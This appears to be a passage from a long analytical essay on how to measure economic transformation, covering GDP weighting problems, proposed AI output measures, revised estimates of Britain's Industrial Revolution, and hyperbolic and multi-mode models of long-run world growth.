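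GDP still records a huge transformation in this example, since by year 14 it is already about 50 times what it would have been with 2 percent growth. It understates only the later progress. At year-14 prices, ten more years of progress in bread would raise output about 330-fold, whereas the chain-weighted figure rises by 16 percent. Trammell does not regard this as a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the 10 percent or so that the fastest-growing East Asian economies have sustained. The new good could also raise measured growth instead of lowering it, if it improves faster than average. But if there were a limit to how much well-being people could get from bread, the slowdown would be more severe, and GDP growth in the final stage would fall to zero even if bread production grew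 faster every year.

This differs from the common complaint that GDP undercounts new goods, which concerns products that first go on sale for less than some buyers would have paid. GDP leaves out those buyers' gain. In Trammell's example, travel first becomes available at a price where nobody wants any, so there is no such gain to leave out.

Baumol's cost disease is a closer parallel. William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones can take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. People who apply this to AI usually assume that some task only humans can do will become a bottleneck. In Trammell's scenario, growth slows even though machines can make everything.

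A commenter objected that this is still the Baumol effect. Suppose that space travel had always been available and that productivity in it had always risen slowly. While bread is scarce, people don't buy travel because they value extra bread more. Once bread is plentiful, they turn to travel, and GDP growth falls towards the slow rate of productivity growth in travel. This version has no new product or burst of automation, and productivity in each good grows at a constant rate, so the slowdown comes entirely from what people want. There is then no particular reason to expect AI to cause it when earlier technologies did not, and past growth remains a reasonable guide.

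Trammell agreed that the effect could be called Baumol-like but disagreed about the timing. He argued that the advance that automates existing production would probably also change which products are possible and which improve fastest, so both changes could well happen together. At 30 percent growth, an economy also soon becomes several orders of magnitude larger, and the turning point only has to come at some point during that expansion. The commenter then asked what product would remain impossible without full automation, however long the economy grew, and could think only of contrived examples, such as human paintings of a fully automated economy. Trammell said he was arguing that the scenario was possible, not that it was likely.

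The commenter seems to be right about the mechanism, since the result depends on the shape of people's preferences in both versions. The remaining disagreement is about future products, and neither side has evidence about those. It makes little difference to measuring the size of the transformation, because on either account real GDP can grow slowly while the output of many goods doubles every year.

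### Smooth curves and sudden changes

US real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960, which Wentworth thought was far too little. He guessed that in 1960 a laptop, a smartphone with maps or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times the average person's yearly income, if anyone could have made it at all. On that basis, output should have risen by a factor of hundreds. To explain the gap, he argued that real GDP at recent prices mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, because anything that has become very cheap gets little weight.

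Wentworth concludes from this that GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because some things would still be scarce (he suggests paintings by the old masters) and these would dominate the calculation. This is his reply to the argument, sometimes made, that AI will change things smoothly because GDP rose smoothly through electricity, cars and computers.

This is correct for the column of the table that uses the final year's prices, where ten years of revolution in brass barely change measured output. Wentworth acknowledges that US statisticians use chain-weighting instead, but expects the long-run picture to be similar, with a few years of good growth before falling prices shrink the sector's weight. In the table, however, chain-weighted output rises more than sevenfold, mostly in the first three years, so the curve is far from smooth.

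The growth in measured output depends heavily on how much people spend on a good when the revolution begins. In the table, brass starts at half of all spending. If it had started at 1 percent, the same ten years would have raised chain-weighted output by only about 4.5 percent, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong for a technology that transforms a small industry. But if AI quickly transformed the production of most of what people buy, real GDP would show it.

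One can also argue that the falling weights are right. A price reflects what buyers would pay for a little more of something, and a little more computing power is worth much less to a person with a smartphone than it was to a bank in 1960. Chain-weighted GDP therefore gives a fair idea of how much people have gained over a short period. It can't measure how much better life is than in 1960, because prices don't show how much people value what they would have bought even at a higher price.

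Wentworth later added that prices are a poor guide to value, but he still thinks GDP at 1960 prices is the best indication of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagrees, arguing that if somebody found a way to make caviar very cheaply and then built a car that ran on it, GDP at today's prices might grow enormously without the world looking especially strange.

### Measures built for AI

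One reader of Wentworth's post imagined a pill that gives people thirty more years of healthy life. The pill would raise GDP a lot if it were expensive at first and gradually became affordable. If it were almost free from the start, GDP would rise very little, and might even fall as people spent less on health care.

Many AI services are more like the free pill. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) report in *Making AI Count* that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million people using its products each week. The national accounts record the subscriptions but no household consumption for everyone else. Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to fill the gap: counting the cost of providing the free service, using the price of the paid version, or running experiments in which people choose between keeping the service and receiving money. The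 paid price probably overstates the value to most free users, who have decided not to pay it, and the cost of provision is a poor measure of what users gain.

Choice experiments can also be used to estimate GDP-B, a more ambitious measure proposed by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It adds to GDP the consumer surplus from new and free goods, meaning the difference between the most people would have paid and what they did pay. GDP-B most directly answers the complaint about free services, but surpluses are hard to add up. Someone with two equally good free chatbots would give up either one for almost nothing but might want a large sum to give up both, so the total depends on whether the researcher asks about them separately or together. GDP-B is also hard to compare with the past. Clean water and antibiotics also gave people enormous surpluses, and a series that includes the surplus from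 chatbots but omits those will make the recent past look better than it was.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) instead measure what AI companies produce. They calculate hours of chip time from estimates of the electricity that US data centres use, then value those hours at rental prices. By this measure, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and the amount of computing roughly tripled each year. The total includes free chatbots because they also use chips.

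Korinek and McKelvey next measure prices much as Nordhaus did for light, with scores on standard tests in place of lumens. They follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell by about 97 percent a year, a factor of 35. The length of answers grew 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer fell by about 94 percent a year, a factor of about 16. Official statisticians consider quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30 percent a year, such as those for semiconductors, exceptional. Since spending grew about 2.4-fold a year, the quantity of AI services grew about 39-fold a year. All AI production, which includes the training of new models, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

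Korinek and McKelvey then imagine that all AI activity takes place on a separate island, which imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP was $251 billion in 2025, about the same as the revenue of US passenger airlines. In 2023 dollars, however, it was $31 trillion, roughly the output of the entire United States. This is the same problem as in the 1949 transistor example, but it appears after only two years. Chain-weighting does not prevent it, because a good whose price is falling loses weight in the index only if spending can move to other goods, and this index contains little besides AI. The $31 trillion therefore shows how fast AI has become cheaper, not the size of an economic transformation. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the improvement in quality had passed directly into final goods, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024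 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that AI makes the present GDP figures materially wrong.

The weakest part of the estimate is its unit. A lumen-hour of light is equally useful from any lamp, but a test score may be a poor measure of how useful a model is at work, as the paper acknowledges. Korinek and McKelvey also had to assume that companies use half of their computing for training, because hardly any data exist. At present, AI models compete with one another, and prices collapse. Korinek and McKelvey built the measure now because this pattern could change abruptly. If AI became a close substitute for workers, people would compare its price with wages. Prices might then fall more slowly, and the growth in capacity would begin to show up in GDP.

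BEA staff have a more cautious plan, which is to build an AI satellite account. A satellite account follows one activity across industries by the same rules as GDP. BEA already has one for the digital economy, which made up 10 percent of US GDP in 2022. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes how far off an AI version is. BEA's tables are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they have no product category that contains only AI. No government agency collects AI prices, so BEA would probably have to rely on private data. The finished account would also cover only the production of AI. A similar account of the steam-engine industry in 1830 would have been accurate and useful, but it would have missed most of the effect of steam, which was in cotton mills and on railways.

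Coyle and Poquiz are mainly concerned with those effects on other industries. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software, which helps to track investment but does little to capture change at a company that keeps buying the same inputs and selling the same products while reorganising all the work in between. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statistics on inputs and outputs, had anyone kept them during the Industrial Revolution, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton but not the arrival of the factory. Some improvements could even reduce recorded output. If a chatbot sorts out which patients need a doctor, unnecessary appointments disappear from GDP. Statisticians also often value government services at what they cost, so a school or tax office that does the same job for less money appears to produce less.

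They propose collecting much more detailed data, including which tasks workers do, how long the tasks take, and what AI services companies buy. This would show where the changes are happening, but it would not produce a single figure for their size, because hours saved, customer ratings and error rates have no common unit.

### Counting physical things

One way to avoid these problems with prices is to count energy, steel or machines instead. A joule or a tonne was the same in 1850 as it will be in 2036. Physical counts require no judgement about what a new product is worth, and they can be made even where nothing is bought or sold. For some purposes, such as planning a power grid, physical quantities are what matter.

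A physical input such as electricity can, however, be a poor guide to output. Coyle and Poquiz call electricity a useful indicator of AI use, and in the forecasts they collected, demand from US data centres grows by between 7 and 18 percent a year until 2030. But in Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, spending on electricity for AI doubled, the amount of computing tripled, and quality-adjusted AI production rose about 24-fold. Similarly, measuring light by the fuel burned to make it would have missed most of the gain that Nordhaus found, which consisted largely of getting more light from the same energy.

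Using several physical quantities brings back the original difficulty. Suppose an economy doubles its output of steel, triples its electricity and makes ten times as many robots. Total output has risen by a factor of between two and ten, depending on the weights. If the weights are tonnes, the robots barely count next to the steel. If they are prices, the statistician has to choose which year's prices to use, as with apples and brass.

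Another measure is how many copies of today's basket of goods a future economy could buy. In Wentworth's example, the first year's basket of three units of apples and three of brass costs $3.30 at the new prices, so the $4.50 that people spend would buy 1.36 baskets. This measure gives the same answer as valuing output at the final year's prices and has the same fault: over long periods, the good that improves least determines the result.

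The choice of weights affects measured growth unless everything grows at the same rate. If apples and brass both double, output doubles whether it is measured at old prices, at new prices or by physical weight. Real economies don't grow like that, but an automated economy that did little except build more of its own machines might come close.

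## Britain's Industrial Revolution: a large change without a clear break

Britain moved to steam power and factory production between roughly 1760 and 1850. Historians who measure this Industrial Revolution also have to choose how much weight to give each industry, because a few grew far faster than the rest. Since the early 1980s, they have greatly revised their estimates of British growth, making the change look much less sudden but only somewhat smaller.

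### The revised growth rates

In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that British TFP grew by 0.2 percent a year before 1800 and by 1.3 percent a year from 1800 to 1830. Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, sees "a modest acceleration rather than a surge" in the newer figures. The table shows estimates of annual TFP growth by Feinstein, by Crafts, and by Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth, and draws on a comparison in Crafts (2002), *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*.

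| Estimate | Late 18th century | Early 19th century | Mid-19th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 0.2% (1761–1800) | 1.3% (1801–30) | 0.8% (1831–60) |
| Crafts | 0.0% (1760–80) | 0.3% (1780–1831) | 0.75% (1831–73) |
| Antràs and Voth | 0.1% (1770–1801) | 0.5% (1801–31) | 0.6% (1831–60) |

Comparing 1.3 with 0.3 overstates the revision a little because the two figures cover different periods. Feinstein's rates average about 0.9 percent a year over 1780–1830, about three times Crafts's figure.

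Feinstein had worked from older figures for national income, which Crafts and Knick Harley then rebuilt. Much of the difference came from the weights given to each industry. The older indexes of industrial output gave too much weight to cotton, which left good records and grew very fast. In a made-up example, cotton makes up 10 percent of industry and grows by 6 percent a year while everything else grows by 1 percent, so industry as a whole grows by 1.5 percent a year. A historian who mistakenly gave cotton a weight of 30 percent would get 2.5 percent.

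Antràs and Voth checked the new figures using prices instead of quantities. If wages, profits and rents together rise faster than the price of what the economy sells, the same inputs must be producing more. Their estimates are much closer to Crafts's than to Feinstein's for the disputed decades.

Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, took the record back another five centuries. Broadberry (2022) explains their method in *British Economic Growth and Development*. For crops, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, using manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of farmers' estates from 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts after that. Their industrial sources include export records for wool and a reconstruction of every blast furnace. They then combined agriculture, industry and services by chain-weighting, using weights from a table of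 the economy in 1841 that they projected backwards and updated only about every fifty years. Some of the components are little more than assumptions. For example, they assumed that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as the population, and they inferred farm output for 1492–1553 from wages and prices.

By these estimates, output per person grew by only 0.48 percent a year between 1700 and 1870. In the first half of the nineteenth century it grew slightly more slowly than between the 1650s and 1700. But the population was growing fast, whereas in the late seventeenth century it had been shrinking slightly.

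The revision changed the total amount of growth much less than it changed productivity growth. At Feinstein's output growth rates, the economy was 2.8 times as large in 1830 as in 1780, while at Crafts's it was 2.3 times as large. For a given level of output in 1830, Crafts's slower growth implies that output in 1780 was about 19 percent higher than Feinstein's rates suggest. This difference matters for the size of the change by 1830 but is a small correction to the change by 1900.

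### The dispute about a break

Crafts thinks that growth changed, although people often call him and Harley gradualists. He estimates that output per worker grew almost half a percentage point a year faster after 1780 than between 1700 and 1780. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together contributed about as much to growth as the whole increase. The "historical discontinuity" he describes is a lasting rise in the growth rate, without a jump in the level of output.

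Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national totals hide the revolution. Growth differed enormously between regions, the statistics rely on adult men's work although women and children did much of the new work, and nobody has good figures for production outside factories. They also doubted that the economy divides neatly into a few modern industries and a stagnant remainder.

Suppose a region produces a tenth of national output and starts growing by 5 percent a year, while the rest of the country grows by 1 percent. National growth starts at 1.4 percent and rises slowly to 2.7 percent after fifty years, when the region produces 44 percent of the total. People in the region would have seen a sudden change, but no single year would stand out in the national series. Berg and Hudson are therefore right that a smooth national total is weak evidence against a local upheaval. The total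 is still the right measure of the size of the national change, provided that it includes the output that was hard to record.

David Greasley and Les Oxley made a statistical case for a distinct break. If a shock such as a bad harvest pushes output 5 percent below its trend, output in a "trend-stationary" economy returns to its old path within a few years. In a "difference-stationary" economy, output never makes up the loss, and it also keeps every unexpected gain. Greasley and Oxley found that British industrial output was difference-stationary between 1780 and 1851 but trend-stationary in the rest of the period from 1700 to 1913. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct era because innovations moved output permanently only in those years.

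Crafts and Terence Mills gave two replies. The first was that an industrial revolution should mean a substantial rise in trend growth, whether or not output returns to trend after a shock. The second was that Greasley and Oxley had compared permanent shocks only with growth along a straight line. If growth speeds up steadily, output follows a curve, and a test based on a straight line can misclassify the bend as a series of permanent shocks. For example, in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) found no sign that output per person returns to trend when they treated the whole period since 1663 as one straight trend. When they split the period at 1707 and 1822, they found clear evidence that it did return in each part.

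With those breaks in place, they estimated the trend growth of output per person as follows, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33 |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09 |

The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty because Crafts and Mills calculated them as if the break dates were known. They had picked those dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account. Greasley and colleagues, who allowed exactly two breaks in data running to 2011, had put them at 1582 and 1853. Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend bend gradually. With that method, growth peaks at about 1.25 percent a year in the mid-nineteenth century, but the errors are so large that growth never differs significantly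 between periods. For total output they preferred a smooth curve, on which growth peaks at 2.27 percent in 1857.

On Crafts and Mills's reading, Britain's growth certainly accelerated, but even the break of 1822 was not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. A year of growth at 1.03 percent after a trend of 0.27 percent would put Britain just under three years ahead of that trend, well short of the ten years needed for a substantial discontinuity.

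### Productivity and the falling importance of land

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) estimates productivity without using GDP. It uses the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population from 1250 to 1870, because both are among the best-recorded series for the period.

Their method rests on a regularity in these two series. When plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, wages rose steeply, since each remaining worker had more land. When the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. After that, wages and population began to rise together. In the simplest version of the model,

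log wage = constant + log productivity − *α* × log labour

where *α* measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages. The result was 0.70, so a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. Once *α* is known, the equation gives productivity for every decade.

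Two further versions of the model are more realistic. The first adds capital. The second also allows land to become less important after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and fodder for working animals. The three versions give very different rates of productivity growth per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to the early 1800s | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
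| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land losing importance | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Land rents are the evidence for the second step. Population and capital grew rapidly after 1760, which should have made land scarce and raised rents sharply, but rents rose only modestly. The model accounts for this with a fall in land's exponent in the production function, from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. Doubling both workers and capital on a fixed amount of land raises output by 38 percent at the old value and 64 percent at the new one. The economy could therefore absorb a growing population much more easily, and less of its growth had to come from productivity.

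Whether this makes the Industrial Revolution less dramatic depends partly on what counts as productivity. Steam engines that free an economy from its dependence on land are also a technical advance, and the versions with fixed exponents count their effect as productivity. The last two versions put productivity growth after 1810 at about 1.5 and 0.5 percent a year. That gap is as wide as the one between Feinstein and Crafts, although both versions describe the same wages and population.

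In the model, 1600 is the most likely date for the start of productivity growth among all the decades between 1550 and 1800. This date is uncertain, since the simplest version of the model gives only a 60 percent probability that growth began before 1640. The researchers assumed the later break and fixed it at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results are not evidence that growth changed in that decade rather than gradually.

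Successive drafts show which findings depend on the modelling. The 2021 abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues' 2023 draft gave 3 percent until 1760 and 6 percent afterwards, and the published rates are 2 and 5 percent. The starting date stayed at 1600 in every version, but the later acceleration became smaller.

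The method also assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker was worth to them. A constant underpayment would make no difference, but if employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the change would appear in the model as productivity growth. A more serious problem is that other methods give different results. Gregory Clark, who combined wages, rents and returns on capital, found productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

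### How large the change was

Great Britain had 6.2 million people and an output of £12.24 per person in 1700, according to Broadberry and colleagues' figures as cited by Crafts and Mills. The table extends output per person to 1900 along Crafts and Mills's trend and multiplies it by census populations. The last column is a rougher estimate based on assumed growth of 1.3 percent a year since 1900, a round figure close to the usual long-run series. All values are in 1700 prices.

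| | 1700 | 1850 | 1900 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | £12 | £24 | £40 | £200 |
| Population (millions) | 6.2 | 20.8 | 37.0 | 67 |
| Total output | £76 million | £490 million | £1.5 billion | £13 billion |

As a check, Crafts's separately published growth rates for total output also imply that it tripled between 1850 and 1900.

Choosing the counterfactual is harder, because "continued pre-industrial growth" could mean several different rates. The trend before 1663 was close to zero. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *English Economic Growth*, found an average of 0.20 percent a year for 1270–1700, but that period includes the spurt after 1663 and the Black Death, which according to Crafts and Mills raised output per person by about 36 percent within a few years. Extending the latest trend in 1700 would give 0.84 percent. Someone who dates the real change to 1822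 would start the counterfactual there and use the preceding century's 0.27 percent.

The next table shows output per person divided by its counterfactual level.

| Counterfactual growth of output per person | Size in 1850 | Size in 1900 | Size today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% a year from 1700 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 0.20% a year from 1700 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| 0.27% a year from 1822 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
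| 0.84% a year from 1700 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

Hardly anyone would defend what the last baseline implies, which is that the Industrial Revolution had made the British poorer by 1850 and has barely raised their output even now. Output per person grew quickly in the late seventeenth century while the population was stagnant or falling, which left more land and capital for each person, and Broadberry points out that this could not have led to sustained growth. A counterfactual therefore needs a reason why growth would have continued, and fitting a line to the most recent decades does not provide one.

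The other three baselines differ by a factor of about 1.5 in 1850 and 2.3 today. The size of the change also grows over time, and by 1900 it is large under all three. Output per person would have reached its actual 1900 level if it had grown steadily at 0.59 percent a year from 1700, with no acceleration.

For total output one also has to decide how many people there would have been. England's population grew by only 0.02 percent a year between the first decade of the fourteenth century and 1700, but by 0.35 percent a year if one starts from the 1550s, when it was still recovering from the plagues. With counterfactual output per person growing by 0.20 percent a year, the results are:

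| Counterfactual population growth | Size in 1850 | Size in 1900 | Size today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year | 4.6 | 12 | 85 |
| 0.35% a year | 2.8 | 6.4 | 29 |

The second row is probably too low because it assumes that an economy still dependent on its land could have supported 0.35 percent more people every year while also making them steadily richer. The wage history before 1600 suggests that it could not.

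The measured change also depends on which places the series cover. Ireland belonged to the United Kingdom from 1801 and had over 30 percent of the UK's population before the famine of 1846, but these series leave out all of Ireland before 1870 and the southern part afterwards. Ireland was much poorer, so including it would lower the levels and could make the measured change larger or smaller. The price problems in Nordhaus's lamp example also affect all the figures, so the true multiples may be higher.

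### What carries over to AI

The British case shows that people can agree a change was large while disagreeing about its speed and starting date. It also shows that an early measurement can be a poor guide to the eventual effect. In 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his improved steam engine, output per person was only about 20 percent above the 0.20 percent baseline, and steam accounted for very little of that. An equally small effect from AI in 2036 would not rule out a much larger one later, but it would not be evidence for one either, since most technologies with small effects go on having small effects.

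The multiples do not carry over to AI. They compare Britain with a country that never industrialised, so the 8.5 for today includes electricity, antibiotics and computers as well as steam. A comparable figure for AI would have to cover everything AI eventually leads to. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, gives a reason to take such indirect effects seriously. He argues that the most important part of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technical progress in the long run, and that AI could do the same by making research more productive.

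*Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post that builds on Bouscasse and colleagues' result, proposes a more specific parallel. Land held back the British economy until coal and steam reduced the need for it, and labour might be a similar constraint today. If AI systems and everything required to build them needed hardly any human work, the size of the population would no longer limit output. The main difficulty, which the post acknowledges, is that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had, and demand could shift towards work that still needs people, such as health care. The post suggests measuring how much labour the AI supply chain uses, from chip design to power stations, and says there appears to have been no serious attempt to do so.

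"Explosive" describes the British case poorly. Land's exponent took a century to fall by about half, and total output never grew much faster than 2.4 percent a year in any of Crafts's periods, far below the 30 percent that usually defines explosive growth. If AI replaced labour as slowly as coal replaced land, the result could be very large by 2126 and hard to see in 2036. Britain's experience is no reason to expect that pace, though, because how quickly coal replaced land depended on how fast people could improve engines, dig mines and build railways.

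## World growth over millennia, with and without a singularity

Britain's growth since 1700 shows no sign of a singularity. People who expect one usually cite a much longer record, in which world economic growth has sped up over thousands of years. Whether that record suggests a singularity depends mostly on the curve fitted to it.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) compiled a series for gross world product, the combined output of all countries. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which Roodman explains in an article for Open Philanthropy as 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a bare subsistence income in 1990 dollars. It ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, about 46,000 times higher.

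### Curves for the same points

The simplest curve is an exponential, which has a constant growth rate, but it fits the whole period very poorly. An exponential connecting the two ends of Roodman's series grows by 0.09 percent a year and doubles about every 780 years. It would put output in 1820 at about $60 trillion, while Roodman's figure is $741 billion.

One way to repair it is to use several exponentials in sequence, so that growth is steady for a long time and then shifts to a faster steady rate. Another is a hyperbola, on which the growth rate rises continuously with output:

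d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of *aY*^*b*. If *b* is 0, growth is exponential. If *b* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does. For any *b* above 0, the solution is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *t*/*t*\*)^(1/*b*), where *t*\* = 1/(*abY*₀^*b*)

As *t* approaches *t*\*, the denominator approaches zero and output grows without bound. The table shows the case *b* = 1 for an economy that starts out growing 1 percent a year, which puts *t*\* at 100 years. The last column shows output divided by what steady 1 percent growth would have produced.

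| Year | Output | Growth rate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.2 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 1.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 4.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 37 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The first doubling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years, twice the length of the first. With a smaller *b*, the doublings shorten more slowly. At *b* = 0.55, each takes 68 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into 3.2 times the length of the first.

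Every hyperbola with *b* above 0 becomes infinite at some date, so finding such a date by fitting one to past growth is no additional evidence that growth will keep following the curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

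### Why growth might rise with size

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason to expect a hyperbola. His model has two parts:

1. Technology limits population. When people learn to grow more food, the population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. If land's exponent in the production function is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually feeds 3 percent more people.
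2. Population drives technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the case *b* = 1. Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each extra billion people. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the end date and how he weighted the periods.

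Kremer also ran a test that doesn't need a long time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500. Population densities in 1500 fit this prediction. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas had 0.36 and Australia had 0.026, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates a 1 in 24 chance that the four inhabited regions' technology would fall in that order at random. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but with so few regions, other differences, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, might explain the ranking.

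Kremer notes that the simple version of his model would produce an infinite population in finite time, but in the full version people eventually become richer and have fewer children, so population growth levels off and falls.

### Roodman's explosion and implosion

Most earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. But a plague also delays later growth, because it leaves fewer people to have ideas. Roodman therefore added a random shock to growth at every instant, plus a term for depreciation. He estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

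He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Chance matters a great deal in the simulations. In a smaller set of twenty, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and some still have not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from output in 2019 instead, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure holds only if the equation is right, which is the main thing in doubt.

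Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its prediction for that date with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and since 1990 it has been persistently low relative to them. The nineteenth century looks like a break that the model can't fully explain, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

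He doesn't believe in infinite output either, and gives two reasons why the real economy would depart from the curve. The first is that innovations take time to spread. In his example, an economy starts with one unit of each input, including technology, and produces one unit of output. Each generation, every input grows by the amount of output, so the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6. Output is technology multiplied by the other inputs, so it goes from 1 to 4 to 36, and then to 1,764. Growth accelerates sharply, but output is still finite after any finite number of generations.

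The second reason is that production uses up natural resources. When Roodman added these to a simulation, the economy took off, exhausted them and collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people can change course when they see a resource running out. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than standard growth models suggest. Output might rise enormously, with AI as the most likely cause, or it might plunge. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the prediction of a singularity in 2047.

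### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the economic historian Brad DeLong's series for world output, replaced its earliest figures, extended it back to two million BC, and fitted a sequence of exponentials to it. His first version adds four exponentials together. His second combines three, using a formula that allows the change from one mode to the next to be sharp or gradual. The sizes in the table, converted from Hanson's figures in doublings, compare output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

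| | Four modes added | Three modes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed middle mode | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Size of the change to farming | 180 | 190 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Possible doubling time of the next mode | 2.6 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

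The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. But a hyperbola has only three numbers to adjust and each of Hanson's versions has eight, so his should fit better even if growth accelerates continuously.

The last row comes from assuming that the next change in doubling time will resemble one of the earlier ones. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. Hanson himself calls such results fantastic, and they are based on only three or four past transitions, one of which is a change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Two fits that describe the past almost equally well give next doubling times that differ by a factor of up to 160.

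Hanson tested his method on data that ended in 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth. It also predicted that industry would become the larger part of the economy in 2020, on the way to growth of about 12 percent a year, and no growth like that has appeared yet.

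A sequence of growth modes avoids a singularity only if one assumes that the sequence stops. Roodman points out that if Hanson's pattern continued, the mode after next would arrive within days, and output would then double within seconds.

### What the early figures can support

Because nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, the early figures are estimates based on population. DeLong estimated income per person from population growth, using a relation that seems to hold in poor societies, and Roodman's starting point is a population multiplied by subsistence income. For most of the period, the output series is therefore population converted into dollars. In *WEEK 2* (2026), notes for a graduate course, DeLong calls his long-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson also concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor.

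The population figures are hardly better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Christiano, who defends the hyperbola, accepts in his reply that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of year 1 could matter a great deal. Kremer's own table shows how much:

| Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Annual growth, year 1 to 1500 |
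|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the first figure growth accelerates, and with the second it slows down. Christiano thinks the real error could easily be larger than this.

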